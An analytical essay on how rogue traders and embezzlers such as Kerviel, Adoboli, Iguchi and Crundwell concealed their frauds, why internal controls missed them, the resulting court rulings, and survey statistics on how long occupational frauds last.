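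Kerviel seems to have hidden losses in the spring of 2007 and gains from late July onwards. In *Kerviel case* (2016), a statement of its position before a court hearing, Société Générale put his unrealised loss in June 2007 at €2.5 billion. The false entries are consistent with this account. The February 2008 list of paired trades shows that these trades added an average of €138 million to his recorded earnings between late April and late June, and subtracted an average of €442 million between August and the end of December. All nine provisions, the first dated 23 July, also reduced his earnings.

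A trader might want to hide a gain because it would reveal the size of the position behind it. A position of €125 million, the limit for the whole desk, could have produced a gain of €1.5 billion only if the market had moved by twelve times the position's value. Anyone who saw the gain would have known that Kerviel had broken the limit.

Kerviel let some of the profit appear in his official results. In December 2007 he moved €1.51 billion of real earnings into another of his portfolios and offset most of it there with fictitious trades that recorded a loss of €1.47 billion. The difference of €39 million more than made up for his €36 million loss on unauthorised trades in shares. The inspectors found no sign that he had embezzled money, but higher official earnings could bring a higher bonus. His fixed salary was €48,500. For 2006 he had received a bonus of €60,000, and for 2007 he asked for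 €600,000 and obtained €300,000, according to the bank.

Between 2 and 18 January 2008, Kerviel bought €49 billion of index futures. The bank's capital at the end of 2007 was €31.3 billion. He had started the year with a large profit and no position in futures, so he was not trying to win back a loss. After discovering the position, the bank sold the futures in secret from 21 to 23 January, in a market that it described as extremely unfavourable, and lost €6.4 billion. Subtracting his hidden 2007 profit gives the net loss of €4.9 billion.

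### What his managers missed

Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and a successor did not take over until 1 April. The head of Delta One, one level higher, made no interim arrangements, so for eleven weeks nobody effectively supervised the desk. Its most senior trader signed off most of the monthly earnings as a formality, and in March Kerviel signed off those of his own main trading account. His hidden position passed €5 billion during this time. But it grew to five times that size in the following three months, under the new manager, so the vacancy better explains how the large positions began than how they lasted.

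The new manager had never run a trading desk. He checked that the desk's net position stayed below €125 million, but the calculation included the fictitious trades, so the check was useless. He did not regularly consult the list of the day's trades or the tool that broke down each trader's profits and losses. The inspectors thought that doing so would have exposed the fraud. He told them that he trusted his traders to answer questions.

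Kerviel's declared earnings were suspicious even without the hidden profit. They rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, when they made up 59% of his desk's earnings. Of the €43 million, €25 million supposedly came from trading rivals' turbos, a business he had started only in July. The inspectors reconstructed those trades one by one and found they had earned him about €3 million. His €25 million ranked him only 15th among the division's 143 traders, so the total alone might not have worried a senior manager who did not know how he was supposed to have made it, though his direct manager should have known.

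Eurex, the German exchange where Kerviel traded DAX futures, sent the bank two letters about him in November 2007. In one question, it said he had bought 6,000 DAX contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. Compliance staff collected Kerviel's explanations and passed them to his manager to verify. The manager did not react, and nobody above him knew about the letters. Kerviel's explanations contradicted Eurex on whether he had been buying or selling, but Eurex had the direction wrong, which may have made the letters seem less alarming. In its second reply, on 10 December, the bank offered a conference call, which Eurex did not take up.

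The exchange also collected margin, as SIMEX had from Barings, but Kerviel's share was harder to see than Leeson's. Société Générale traded so much that it paid its margin calls to each clearing house as one daily total, which hid his gains and losses. It covered most of the initial deposits with bonds instead of cash. From April 2007, Kerviel's main trading account accounted for about a quarter of the deposits its division owed in Frankfurt, and for as much as 60% in early November. The staff who supplied the bonds received a daily breakdown by account, but their job was to cover the total, and they did not know that one of the accounts was his alone. A monthly breakdown of the costs went to a manager five levels above Kerviel, who would not have studied it in detail. The two managers who might have recognised that something was wrong did not receive it.

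Those two managers did have other figures for his cash. In July 2007 the division's treasurer told the head of Delta One that Kerviel's account had two loans of €500 million each. The head of Delta One asked Kerviel only whether he needed to renew them, and Kerviel answered that a client had repaid a product. At the end of December the account showed a surplus of €1.3 billion. Some other Delta One accounts had similar balances, but these amounts had no connection with the work Kerviel was supposed to be doing. A comparable turbo account had an average balance of minus €110 million.

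His main account also paid €6.2 million in brokerage fees in 2007, or 28% of what it earned before fees. Most of this went to Fimat, a brokerage that Société Générale owned. Fimat noticed how fast one of the desks he used was growing and opened an inquiry in November. Its investigators suggested contacting the parent bank, but Fimat's management thought this premature. The inquiry was unfinished when the bank discovered the fraud.

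Kerviel was also reluctant to take holidays. The head of Delta One raised this with him four times and accepted his explanations, in which he repeatedly mentioned his father's death. The inspectors gave this signal less weight than the others. Kerviel had to keep cancelling and replacing his false trades, and someone covering for him might have found them. Some banks make leave compulsory for this reason.

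### Seventy-four alerts

Accounts differ on how many alerts the bank's own controls raised. In 2016 Société Générale answered a question about "75 warnings", but the final Mission Green report lists 74. The inspectors say in a footnote that they dropped an alert from their interim report of February 2008, which probably explains the difference.

By an alert they meant an e-mail exchange in which control staff had found something wrong with Kerviel's transactions. They divided the 74, which run from June 2006 to January 2008, according to their connection with the fraud:

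- 39 had a direct link, and further investigation of them could have exposed it.
- 25 had an indirect link, because fraudulent trades had contributed to an anomaly among many other transactions.
- 10 had no link that the inspectors could establish.

The bank therefore had 39 good opportunities, and some of these overlapped because several departments sometimes raised the same problem. But the list covers only what the control staff raised by e-mail, so it leaves out the Eurex letters and the refused holidays.

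Some of the alerts concerned very large amounts. In June 2007 accountants comparing the bank's records with those of ClickOptions found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. In July the operations staff noticed a transaction with a face value of €7 billion that listed a placeholder instead of a counterparty. Other alerts concerned details that made little sense, such as a trade due to mature on a Saturday.

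The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had failed to follow procedure on a control that could have revealed the fraud. In the other cases staff followed the procedures, which mostly required them to remove discrepancies. If the front office's records contained a trade that the back office's did not, Kerviel said it was a mistake and cancelled it. The two sets of records then agreed, and the employee could close the case. No procedure required anyone to ask why a trader made so many mistakes, or to tell a superior about them. In one case the back office accepted an e-mail promising that Kerviel would cancel a trade. The market-risk team, which raised 25 of the 74 alerts, blamed recurring problems with recording trades in the computer systems.

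The bank had also divided the controls among several departments. Kerviel varied his methods to avoid dealing repeatedly with the same people, so each of them saw only a few odd trades. He understood their procedures because he had worked in the middle office, and he still had friends there. By 2007 the middle office was short of staff, while the volume of trades had doubled in a year. The bank had no check on cancelled trades, which would have been the most useful one because Kerviel had to cancel almost every fictitious trade he entered. A weekly count of each trader's cancellations might have made him stand out. The bank also had no checks on trades with delayed start dates, on placeholder counterparties or on provisions during the month.

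The inspectors emphasized missing controls, which was convenient for employees who had accepted explanations they did not understand. Their account is still persuasive, because people in many departments accepted such explanations over eighteen months, and it seems unlikely that they were all unusually careless.

### How a capital calculation exposed him

Counterparty risk is the risk that the other party to a trade will not pay what it owes. Regulators require banks to hold capital against it. A trade between two companies in the same group counts as free of this risk. A collateral agreement reduces the risk by requiring the other party to hand over security.

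At the end of 2007, Kerviel was hiding his profit behind eight fictitious forwards with ClickOptions. A forward is like a futures contract, but two parties agree it privately. On 2 January he asked the operations staff to replace ClickOptions with Baader, a small outside broker, and they changed the records the next day. Société Générale had no collateral agreement with Baader, so on paper the bank now had an enormous unsecured exposure to it.

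The exposure appeared in the risk department's daily report on 7 January and was so large that the staff suspected an error. When a colleague asked Kerviel about it the next day, he wrote that "this materializes the give up of puts made late". She later admitted to the inspectors that she had not understood him. On 9 January he cancelled the eight trades, and the next morning his assistant entered the €1.49 billion provision that kept the profit hidden. The exposure disappeared from the daily report, and the risk department considered the problem solved.

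Cancelling a trade had worked for Kerviel many times, but this time it failed because the accountants had a copy of the records. The back office had sent them the file for the year-end capital calculation on 8 January, a day before he cancelled eight forwards. When the accountants ran the calculation on 15 January, those forwards added about €3 billion to the total from which the bank worked out its minimum capital. The later cancellation did not settle the question for the accountants, because they had to decide what belonged in the figures for 31 December.

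They questioned Kerviel by e-mail and telephone for two days and could not follow his answers. Other departments were less persistent. One employee, relying on papers that Kerviel had forged, confirmed that the documents were in order. By the time several accountants met Kerviel on 17 January, he had learned that the problem was the missing collateral agreement, so he told them that his real counterparty was a different bank. The list of forged e-mails in the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Arrêt de la Cour d'Appel* (2012) indicates that he meant Deutsche Bank. The change reduced the €3 billion to about €390 million. The accountants and the finance staff then asked him for a signed contract.

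On the morning of 18 January they telephoned the trading division. An employee there was surprised by the amount and by seeing a broker as the counterparty, and he went to see Kerviel in person. Kerviel sent him another forged e-mail. Managers met that evening, and one proposed calling a contact at Deutsche Bank the next day, a Saturday. The call established that the trades did not exist. A team of twenty searched the records over the weekend and had found the €49 billion position by 20 January.

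Nobody had been looking for that position. The accountants were asking about eight trades that hid the previous year's profit, and Kerviel was still buying futures while they exchanged e-mails about those trades. The discovery was partly luck, since a counterparty with a collateral agreement with the bank would have produced a much smaller figure. But this alert also succeeded where so many had failed because the accountants needed an explanation they could use in their calculation, and somebody eventually asked the supposed counterparty instead of Kerviel.

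### Who else knew

The inspectors concluded that Kerviel's superiors and fellow traders had not known how large his positions were or how he hid them. His managers had tolerated his directional trades during the day and had seen smaller breaches. In October 2007, for example, the risk department told them that the desk had exceeded its limit by €10 million because of shares Kerviel had held overnight. Kerviel himself replied and confirmed the breach, and his direct manager did not investigate the cause.

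According to Société Générale, Kerviel changed his account. The bank quotes him as telling investigators "I hid my positions by entering fictitious trades" and admitting that it therefore did not know about them. He later argued that the weak controls made his managers complicit, or even that they had encouraged him. He claimed, for instance, that the bank had raised his personal limit from €1 million to €5 million because of the Allianz affair. The bank denied this and said the limit had risen with his experience. The bank was his opponent in court and had every reason to stress the change in his account. Kerviel gave his version in a memoir published in 2010.

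Société Générale's main argument is that Kerviel would not have needed hundreds of false trades if his managers had approved. But even if a manager had been willing to ignore the positions, the false trades would still have been needed to hide them from the risk department and the accountants. Kerviel's early admission and the size of the positions are better evidence that his managers had not approved. A manager might accept a breach of €10 million in return for higher profits, but he would gain little from a €30 billion bet that could destroy the bank and whose profit never appeared in his desk's results.

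In February 2008 the inspectors had found no sign of collusion, but by May they suspected a trading assistant who handled Kerviel's transactions. The assistant worked in the middle office and reported to the operations division, so he was supposed to be the first check on Kerviel. He had entered 115 of the fictitious trades, and seven provisions, each of more than €50 million, carried his user name. The inspectors put his share of the fictitious trades at almost 15%, although 115 out of their total of 1,062 is only about 11%. On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an e-mail with the subject "Valo JK + EUR 1,464,129,513". The figure was very close to the hidden profit that the inspectors later calculated, and they argued that nobody could have arrived at it without knowing about the fictitious trades.

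The inspectors could not question the assistant about this because of the criminal investigation, and they wrote that it was for the courts to confirm whether he had colluded. The courts convicted only Kerviel. The assistant may have entered what Kerviel asked him to enter without understanding its purpose, as some people at Barings apparently did for Leeson. The practical result was similar either way. Other departments often took questions about Kerviel's trades to the assistant first. In July 2007 the assistant asked Kerviel for an explanation and passed it on unchanged, and it would have looked more credible because it came from someone outside the front office.

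### The French rulings

On 5 October 2010 the criminal court in Paris found Kerviel guilty of breach of trust, fraudulently entering data in a computer system, forgery and using forged documents. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and banned him for life from trading. It also ordered him to repay the entire loss, €4,915,610,154. The Paris appeal court confirmed the judgment on 24 October 2012.

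On 19 March 2014 the Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, upheld Kerviel's conviction but struck down the damages. Until then, French criminal courts could not reduce a victim's compensation for a deliberate property offence on the grounds that the victim had been careless. Le Club des juristes (2016) explained that the court abandoned this rule and faulted the appeal judges for ignoring the bank's failings. The court sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Versailles.

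The Versailles court decided on 23 September 2016 that Kerviel was only partly responsible for the loss and owed the bank €1 million, about 0.02% of the original sum. The judges blamed more than isolated lapses by individual employees. They wrote, in passages that Kerviel's lawyers later quoted, that managers had chosen to favour risk-taking for profit and that the bank's many faults had played a major and decisive part in causing the loss. According to the legal journal Petites Affiches (2016), the outcome suited the case but raised questions of legal principle. France's banking regulator had already fined Société Générale for its poor controls.

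The reduction in damages did not mean that the bank had known about the fraud, because a bank can contribute to a loss by failing to look for fraud, even if nobody there knows of any. Ouriemmi and Gérard (2017), in *La responsabilisation de la Société Générale*, describe the bank as accountable in civil law and Kerviel alone as guilty in criminal law.

On 7 June 2016 a Paris labour court ruled that Société Générale had dismissed Kerviel unlawfully. French employers must begin disciplinary proceedings within two months of learning about misconduct, and the court held that the bank had seen Kerviel exceed his limits before January 2008. The court awarded him about €450,000, including his 2007 bonus. The bank replied that the breaches it had seen were tiny compared with the positions he had hidden.

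The Cour d'appel de Paris (2018) overturned this judgment, and the Cour de cassation (2021) rejected Kerviel's final appeal on 17 March 2021. His lawyers had argued that he could be guilty of breach of trust even if the bank had known what he was doing, so the labour courts could decide for themselves whether it had known. The Cour de cassation held that the conviction depended on the finding that he had concealed his trades from the bank, and that later courts had to accept that finding. It also upheld the appeal court's view that the bank's serious control failures had made the fraud possible but did not make Kerviel's misconduct any less grave.

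## Other traders and embezzlers, and what exposed them

Société Générale's loss in January 2008 prompted other banks to examine their controls. The Swiss bank UBS did so that July and found no weakness that a rogue trader could exploit systematically over a long period. By December one of its traders in London, Kweku Adoboli, was using false entries to hide unauthorised trades. He continued until September 2011 and lost the bank $2.3 billion.

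Other insiders went undetected for far longer than Kerviel. Toshihide Iguchi hid trading losses at the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank, for eleven years, and Rita Crundwell stole from the city of Dixon, Illinois, for more than twenty. Both used simpler methods than Kerviel, so skill at concealment does not explain why they lasted longer.

### Kweku Adoboli at UBS

Adoboli started in the UBS back office in 2003 and became a trader in 2006. According to the BBC's *Kweku Adoboli*, he learned in the back office how to alter records, as he later did to hide his trades. His desk dealt in exchange-traded funds, which are bundles of shares that investors can buy and sell like a single share. The desk could also trade with the bank's own money. From the spring of 2011, its limit was $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day.

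The Financial Services Authority, Britain's financial regulator at the time, fined UBS £29.7 million over the case. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) draws on an independent investigation, which found that Adoboli had lost the money mainly on index futures, as Leeson and Kerviel had. He hid these positions in three ways:

- He entered futures trades with other parts of the bank that never took place. A real internal trade appears in the records of two desks, but the front office's system accepted the word "internal" as the name of the other party and did not create a matching entry.
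- He was late in entering real futures trades in the system that tracked the desk's risk, which let him manipulate its reported profit.
- He invented trades in exchange-traded funds. Some had prices far from the market's, and some had a delayed settlement date, so no payment fell due for a while.

Unlike Société Générale, UBS had a system that could list cancelled, amended and late trades for a supervisor to approve. In April 2011 Adoboli's desk moved to a new division and got a supervisor in the United States. The reports on its fund trades kept going to the previous supervisor, who was no longer responsible for the desk. The report on futures trades, which might have exposed Adoboli, did not work until 26 August 2011, and after that it went only to him and the other traders on the desk.

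UBS's 2008 review found that reports on cancelled and amended trades were a poor way to spot abnormal trading, and suggested a separate look at the controls on exchange-traded funds. A follow-up review in December 2010 concluded that the new system had improved supervision. It also concluded that the separate look was unnecessary because internal auditors had recently covered the desk, where Adoboli had by then been hiding trades for two years.

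Staff in other departments found traces of the invented trades in the summer of 2011. From mid-July a daily check listed an internal trade with no other party. A junior employee accepted Adoboli's explanation, and Adoboli reversed the trade in August. On 19 August his supervisor learned of more one-sided trades. Adoboli said he was building a position for a client and had been too busy to enter the right kind of trade. Managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable but did not investigate properly. During August he also asked the accountants who checked the desk's results to suspend or adjust $1.6 billion of profits and losses, and the junior employee who handled these requests did not question them adequately.

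The month-end check for July had shown a discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs. UBS formally asked Adoboli about it on 24 August, and a risk committee then concluded that no money was at risk. He cleared the discrepancy on 31 August, and the next day the operations staff confirmed that no positions remained open. UBS discovered the fraud two weeks later.

The FSA's explanation resembles that of Société Générale's inspectors. The operations staff thought their job was to help traders clear discrepancies, and junior employees expected this desk to produce a lot of them. Managers also had reason to look more closely because the desk's reported income rose from $9 million in the whole of 2010 to $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. The desk's higher limits would explain some increase, but income grew several times faster than the limits did, and no manager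 asked how. The desk also broke its limits four times between 23 June and 15 July. On one occasion, the supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit while reminding them that they needed permission.

William Steward, an accountant at UBS, led the inquiry that ended Adoboli's trading. The BBC reports that Steward examined the trades and asked difficult questions about them. On 14 September, when Steward was already close to finding out, Adoboli left the office and sent him an email in which he appeared to admit booking false trades. Adoboli offered to return and explain the positions in person.

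At his trial Adoboli said that senior managers had known what he was doing and had encouraged him to take risks, according to the BBC's *Kweku Adoboli jailed for fraud over £1.4bn UBS loss*. In November 2012 a jury convicted him of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting, and he received seven years in prison. An insider can evidently put his employer in great danger while trying to make money for it. Keith (2012), in *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith*, accepted that Adoboli had started mainly to maximise the bank's profits, and that his bonus and career were secondary. But as the market fell, he took ever larger positions to recover his losses, and at one stage the bank stood to lose $11.8 billion.

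### Toshihide Iguchi at Daiwa

Iguchi joined Daiwa's New York branch in 1976 and handled back-office paperwork for bond trading. He became a trader in 1984 but, according to Time's *A Blown Billion*, kept doing the books because the office was so small. He traded US Treasury securities, which are loans to the American government and much simpler than the futures and options that ruined Barings. Early on, he lost about $200,000.

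Iguchi traded and also ran the branch's custody department, which looked after securities belonging to Daiwa and its customers. The Federal Reserve (1995), the US central bank, summarised his written confession in a notice of charges against Daiwa. Iguchi said that he had lost about $1.1 billion in eleven years, sold securities from the custody accounts to cover the loss, falsified the branch's records, and lied to auditors and examiners. Prosecutors alleged some 30,000 unauthorised transactions, or about fifty a week.

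Iguchi sold securities from Daiwa's account at Bankers Trust, which sent the branch a correct statement every month. Usborne (1995), in *Dark secret of Mr 52*, reported that the statements came to Iguchi first. He disposed of them and forged replacements on Bankers Trust's stationery. His last forgery showed $4.6 billion of securities, but when Daiwa asked Bankers Trust directly, it learned that the account held only $3.5 billion. Iguchi's lawyer claimed that the trading losses were nearer $650 million, but $1.1 billion was missing.

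Daiwa could have asked Bankers Trust for the balance at any time. When shareholders later sued the bank's directors, the Osaka District Court's main criticism was that the bank had not done so. Yamada summarises the ruling in *The Daiwa Bank Case (1999)*. The branch carried out monthly inspections, internal auditors made their own visits, and outside accountants audited the books, but none of them obtained the balance directly from Bankers Trust. They let the branch's custody section fetch the statement and then compared it with the branch's ledger. Iguchi had falsified both, so the two matched. The court called this way of checking gross negligence and ordered a former manager of the branch to pay $530 million.

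The Federal Reserve blamed the fraud on Daiwa's failure to keep trading apart from record-keeping and custody. The court noted that the branch already had rules separating traders from clerks in 1984. It declined to blame the length of the fraud on how the branch had divided its work, because it could not establish exactly how Iguchi had carried out his trades. Both views can be right. Iguchi would have found it much harder to take the securities if someone else had run the custody department, but even with him in charge of everything, a letter to Bankers Trust would have revealed that they were gone.

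American examiners had criticised the branch's weak controls in November 1992 and November 1993. Iguchi and other officials at the branch led them to believe that he no longer ran both trading and custody. The Federal Reserve later had reason to think that he still controlled custody and some of the trading. In Senate testimony, *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks*, Helfer (1995), the head of the agency that insures American bank deposits, accused the branch's senior managers of setting out to deceive the examiners. The managers had given written notice that the two duties had been separated when they had not.

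Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told senators that "some clues were missed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995). The Fed's examiners had objected to Iguchi's two jobs but had not focused on the possibility that he was using them to hide the misuse of customers' securities. Barings' internal auditors made much the same mistake with Leeson in 1994.

Iguchi confessed before anyone caught him, in a letter dated 13 July 1995 that reached Daiwa's president, Akira Fujita, on 24 July. Time reported that he wrote in the letter that a reorganisation in 1993 had made it hard to keep hiding the losses. If that was true, the examiners' complaints had some effect even though the branch had misled the examiners. But he kept hiding the losses for more than a year and a half after the reorganisation, so it can hardly be the only reason he confessed.

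Daiwa then concealed the loss itself. Fujita told Japan's finance ministry about it on 8 August but did not inform the American authorities until 18 September. In the meantime, the branch manager falsified the branch's records, including the statement of what it held at Bankers Trust, just as Iguchi had done. Yamada writes that the directors apparently feared for the bank's survival. The bank had $197 billion of assets and could absorb the trading loss. Because of the cover-up, however, Daiwa pleaded guilty to 16 criminal charges and paid a fine of $340 million, and regulators ended its business in the United States.

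### Rita Crundwell in Dixon

Crundwell began working in Dixon's finance department in 1970, while she was still at school. In 1983 she became comptroller, in charge of the city's finances. Dixon has fewer than 16,000 people. In *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois put her thefts at $53,740,394 and described how she carried them out.

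On 18 December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that only she controlled. She called it "RSCDA – Reserve Fund", whose initials stood for a sewer fund that did not exist. She moved money from various accounts into the city's real capital projects account, and from there into the secret one. She forged 159 invoices from the State of Illinois to satisfy the city's auditors.

The transfers on 8 September 2009 were typical. Crundwell wrote two cheques on city accounts, for $150,000 and $200,000, and paid both into the capital projects account. Later that day she moved the $350,000 into her secret account and forged an invoice for a sewer project to explain the transfer. She then paid $225,000 from the secret account into the account of her horse-breeding business, which did not have enough money to cover its cheque for a horse it had just bought, called Pizzazzy Lady.

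Crundwell took a little over $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008, the year she stole the most. The thefts forced Dixon to cut its budget. At budget meetings, she told the council that the city was short of money because of the economic downturn and late payments from the state.

Statements for the secret account arrived by post. Crundwell collected the city's mail herself, and when she was away, a relative or another city employee collected it and set her letters aside. In 2011 she took twelve weeks of unpaid leave on top of four weeks of paid holiday. The employee who stood in for her asked for all the city's bank statements, found the unfamiliar account, and showed its records to the mayor. The mayor had never heard of the account and reported her to the authorities that autumn.

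She pleaded guilty in November 2012 and was sentenced the following February to 19 years and 7 months. President Biden commuted the sentence in December 2024, which angered people in Dixon, according to Shaw Local's *From arrest to commutation the full story of Rita Crundwell* (2024). The city recovered far more than most victims of fraud do. By her sentencing, the sale of her horses, vehicles and other belongings had raised nearly $9.5 million after costs. Two accounting firms and a bank also agreed to pay $40 million to settle the city's lawsuit, according to the ABA Journal's *Bank and accountants to pay $40M settlement in city embezzlement case*. The accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen paid about $36 million of this. Before legal fees, the two sums equal about 92% of what she stole.

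### Why a theft can outlast a hidden trade

Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli each hid their trades for between two and a half and three years, while Crundwell stole for almost twenty-one. One reason is that Crundwell decided how much to take, whereas losses on an open futures position can grow without the trader doing anything. Crundwell could have taken less for a while if she had become nervous, and even her largest year accounted for only about 11% of her total. Leeson couldn't slow the Nikkei's fall, and he lost about a quarter of his total in one day.

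Her thefts also took less work to keep hidden. Once she had recorded $350,000 as the cost of a sewer project and the auditors had accepted the invoice, the city's books balanced and nobody expected to find the money in an account later. She only had to keep the bank statements away from her colleagues. A trader's hidden loss stays on the books until he wins the money back or someone finds it, so Leeson and Kerviel had to keep renewing their false entries.

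Crundwell's thefts were large enough for Dixon to notice that it was short of money, though embezzlers may often take sums too small for anyone to notice. In 2008 she stole about $370 for every inhabitant. The city had no reason to suspect theft, because the thefts had grown gradually over many years without causing a sudden drop in its funds, and a recession and late payments from the state government were believable causes of a shortage.

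Iguchi is an exception to this contrast between traders and thieves. He was a trader who lasted eleven years, seemingly because he also stole. Each of Leeson's requests for cash gave London a chance to ask what the money was for, whereas Iguchi could cover a loss by selling securities that only he was counting. His losses averaged about $100 million a year, and the account still held $3.5 billion when he confessed, so he was in no danger of running out. How long an insider lasts may therefore depend more on having access to money that nobody else checks than on whether he trades or steals.

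### Compulsory leave

Iguchi almost never took more than two or three days off at a time, and his superiors admired his diligence. Kerviel avoided holidays too. To prevent this, many banks require employees in sensitive jobs to stay away from work for at least two weeks in a row.

American supervisors restated the two-week absence rule after Daiwa. In December 1996 the Federal Reserve sent the banks it supervised its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), with a letter that mentioned recent trading losses "caused by illegal activities" but did not name Daiwa. The rule was older than the guidance, and Helfer told the Senate that examiners had several times criticised another Daiwa company in New York, Daiwa Trust, for not enforcing it. Traders at Daiwa Trust had lost about $97 million in the mid-1980s, and managers had hidden the losses by moving them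 to companies in the Cayman Islands. The examiners' repeated criticism of its holiday policy did not expose the losses or the concealment.

The reasoning behind the rule is that most frauds need the culprit to be constantly present, to intercept the statement, answer the accountant's question or cancel the false trade before it falls due. If the culprit is away and a substitute opens the post, the fraud may be discovered even if no one suspected it.

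The Federal Reserve attached several conditions, because a holiday alone does not achieve this. Another employee must do the absent person's daily work, a condition the guidance describes as of "primary importance". The bank must cut off the absent person's remote access to its systems, and colleagues must not carry out instructions from that person. The absence must last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. Banks may rotate employees between jobs instead of sending them on leave. They should record any exceptions and tell their internal auditors about them.

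The Dixon case shows why the conditions matter. Crundwell was entitled to four weeks of holiday a year, and while she was away she was protected by colleagues who set her letters aside on her instructions and had no reason to see any harm in it. Her fraud ended only when a substitute took over the records and asked for every statement. At Barings, too, Leeson's absence in January 1995 left a margin shortfall unexplained, but no one took over his books to look for the cause.

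Two weeks might also be too short for some frauds. Kerviel entered fictitious trades that did not start for several weeks, and Adoboli used trades with delayed settlement, so either man could have prepared for a short absence by choosing later dates. Iguchi forged monthly statements and might have been able to take his holiday between two of them. The Federal Reserve's condition about pending transactions would deal with delayed trades if a bank applied it strictly, but the absence could then last much longer than two weeks. It would be more practical for the substitute to review the absent trader's open trades and confirm a few with the counterparties.

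The evidence for compulsory leave is weaker than its popularity among supervisors suggests. Among these cases, only Crundwell's came to light through an absence, and her leave was voluntary. The Osaka court rejected the shareholders' argument that Daiwa's directors had been negligent for not making holidays compulsory, but that ruling concerned the directors' legal duties and did not settle whether two weeks away from the office would have exposed Iguchi. It probably would have if his substitute had received a genuine statement from Bankers Trust.

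### Whether independent records exposed them

Several of these cases suggest that insiders are exposed when someone consults a record or person they do not control. The table shows how well each case fits this hypothesis.

| Insider and post | Hidden for | Loss | What ended it | Fit with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Leeson, general manager and trader, Barings' Singapore subsidiary | About 2½ years | £927 million | A clerk sent from London could not reconcile the books, and Leeson fled | Good, although colleagues found the account only after he had left |
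| Jérôme Kerviel, trader, Société Générale | About 2½ years | €4.9 billion | Accountants had a copy of trades he had cancelled, and the supposed counterparty had no such trades | Good |
| Toshihide Iguchi, bond trader and head of custody, Daiwa's New York branch | 11 years | $1.1 billion | He confessed by letter | None |
| Kweku Adoboli, trader, UBS in London | About 2¾ years | $2.3 billion | He confessed by email after an accountant questioned his trades | Partial |
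| Rita Crundwell, comptroller, city of Dixon | Almost 21 years | $53.7 million | Her substitute asked for all the city's bank statements | Good |

Kerviel's and Crundwell's cases fit best, because in both somebody obtained information without going through the insider, who had no chance to alter it first. Leeson's case is close, because the clerk came from outside his office. Adoboli's is harder to classify. UBS's records had shown discrepancies for weeks, and he had explained them away. Steward's questions seem to have persuaded him that he could not continue, but he disclosed the false trades himself.

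The table supports the hypothesis less than it appears to, because the hypothesis could hardly have been false. Unless an insider confesses or makes a careless mistake, the information that exposes him has to come from something he does not control. A more useful question is how long such information was available before anyone used it. Bankers Trust produced accurate statements for the whole eleven years of Iguchi's fraud. Crundwell's bank issued statements on her secret account for two decades. The exchanges in Singapore and Germany wrote to Barings and Société Générale about Leeson's and Kerviel's positions weeks before the two were exposed. None of this ended the frauds sooner, because the employers either let the insider handle the record or asked the insider to explain it.

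An independent record therefore helps only if somebody other than the insider obtains it and checks the insider's explanation with a third party. In most of these cases, that check would have taken a letter or a telephone call. But the employees who found discrepancies usually had many others to clear, nearly all of them innocent, and calling an outside bank about each one would have taken a great deal of time and implied that a colleague was lying. A firm could reasonably decide to make such calls only for a random sample of trades and for the largest discrepancies. Helfer told the Senate that the deposit insurer was considering having its own examiners confirm a sample of trades with outside parties, but was weighing the extra time and expense.

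The insiders also knew which records their colleagues would look at. All four traders had worked in a back office or middle office before they began to trade, and Crundwell had spent twenty years in Dixon's finance department when she opened her secret account. This experience helps explain why routine checks failed against these five people. It is easy to prepare for a check when you know its date and which document will be used, especially if you used to carry it out yourself. This does not mean that former back-office staff are especially likely to commit fraud, since many honest traders may have started there too.

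Iguchi is the clear exception, and his case should worry anyone who relies on the other four. Daiwa's inspectors did not obtain a statement directly from Bankers Trust until he told Daiwa to expect a shortfall. There is no sign that they were about to change their method, and he had enough securities left to cover many more years of losses. Someone in his position who did not want to confess might never have been caught.

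## Surveys and statistics on how long frauds last

The five insiders described so far are well known because their frauds were unusually large, so they are a poor guide to how long a typical fraud lasts. The best figures on more ordinary cases come from ACFE, whose 2026 survey covers 2,402 frauds in 143 countries. The median duration was 12 months, and the median loss to the employer was $104,000. The average loss was $1,457,000, fourteen times the median, because of a few enormous cases.

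Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli each went undetected for two and a half to three years, longer than roughly four-fifths of the frauds in the survey. Iguchi's and Crundwell's frauds lasted more than five years, as did 5% of those in the survey.

The frauds in the survey were probably larger and lasted longer than most that examiners see. ACFE asked each examiner only for their largest case, though 29% had investigated more than twenty cases in the previous two years, and larger frauds tend to last longer. The survey also leaves out small thefts that managers handled without calling in an examiner.

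The median fraud lasted 18 months in the 2016 edition of ACFE's report and has lasted 12 months in editions since 2022. The median loss has moved less steadily, and *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) put it at $145,000. Each edition draws on a new set of cases, so quicker detection is only one possible explanation for the shorter frauds.

### Duration and loss

The first three columns of this table come from the 2026 survey. The last column, calculated as explained below, shows what the survey would have found if every fraud ran the same risk of discovery.

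| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss | Share expected at one constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 | 29% |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | 21% |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | 15% |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | 10% |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | 13% |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | 6% |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | 3% |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | 3% |

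ACFE calculates that every month without detection adds $9,400 to the loss. Long frauds also cost more partly because more of them were committed by people who could take large sums quickly. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months and took $50,000, those by managers lasted 14 months and took $125,000, and those by owners and executives lasted 23 months and took $475,000. Owners and executives therefore took more than three times as much per month as ordinary employees. A company that caught its executives a year sooner would save money, but the table is not enough to calculate how much.

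The median fraud lasted 12 months whether it had one culprit, two, or three or more, even though each extra person could have given the others away. The median loss rose from $55,000 with one culprit to $324,000 with three or more. Perhaps accomplices make up for the added risk by getting round checks that would stop one person acting alone.

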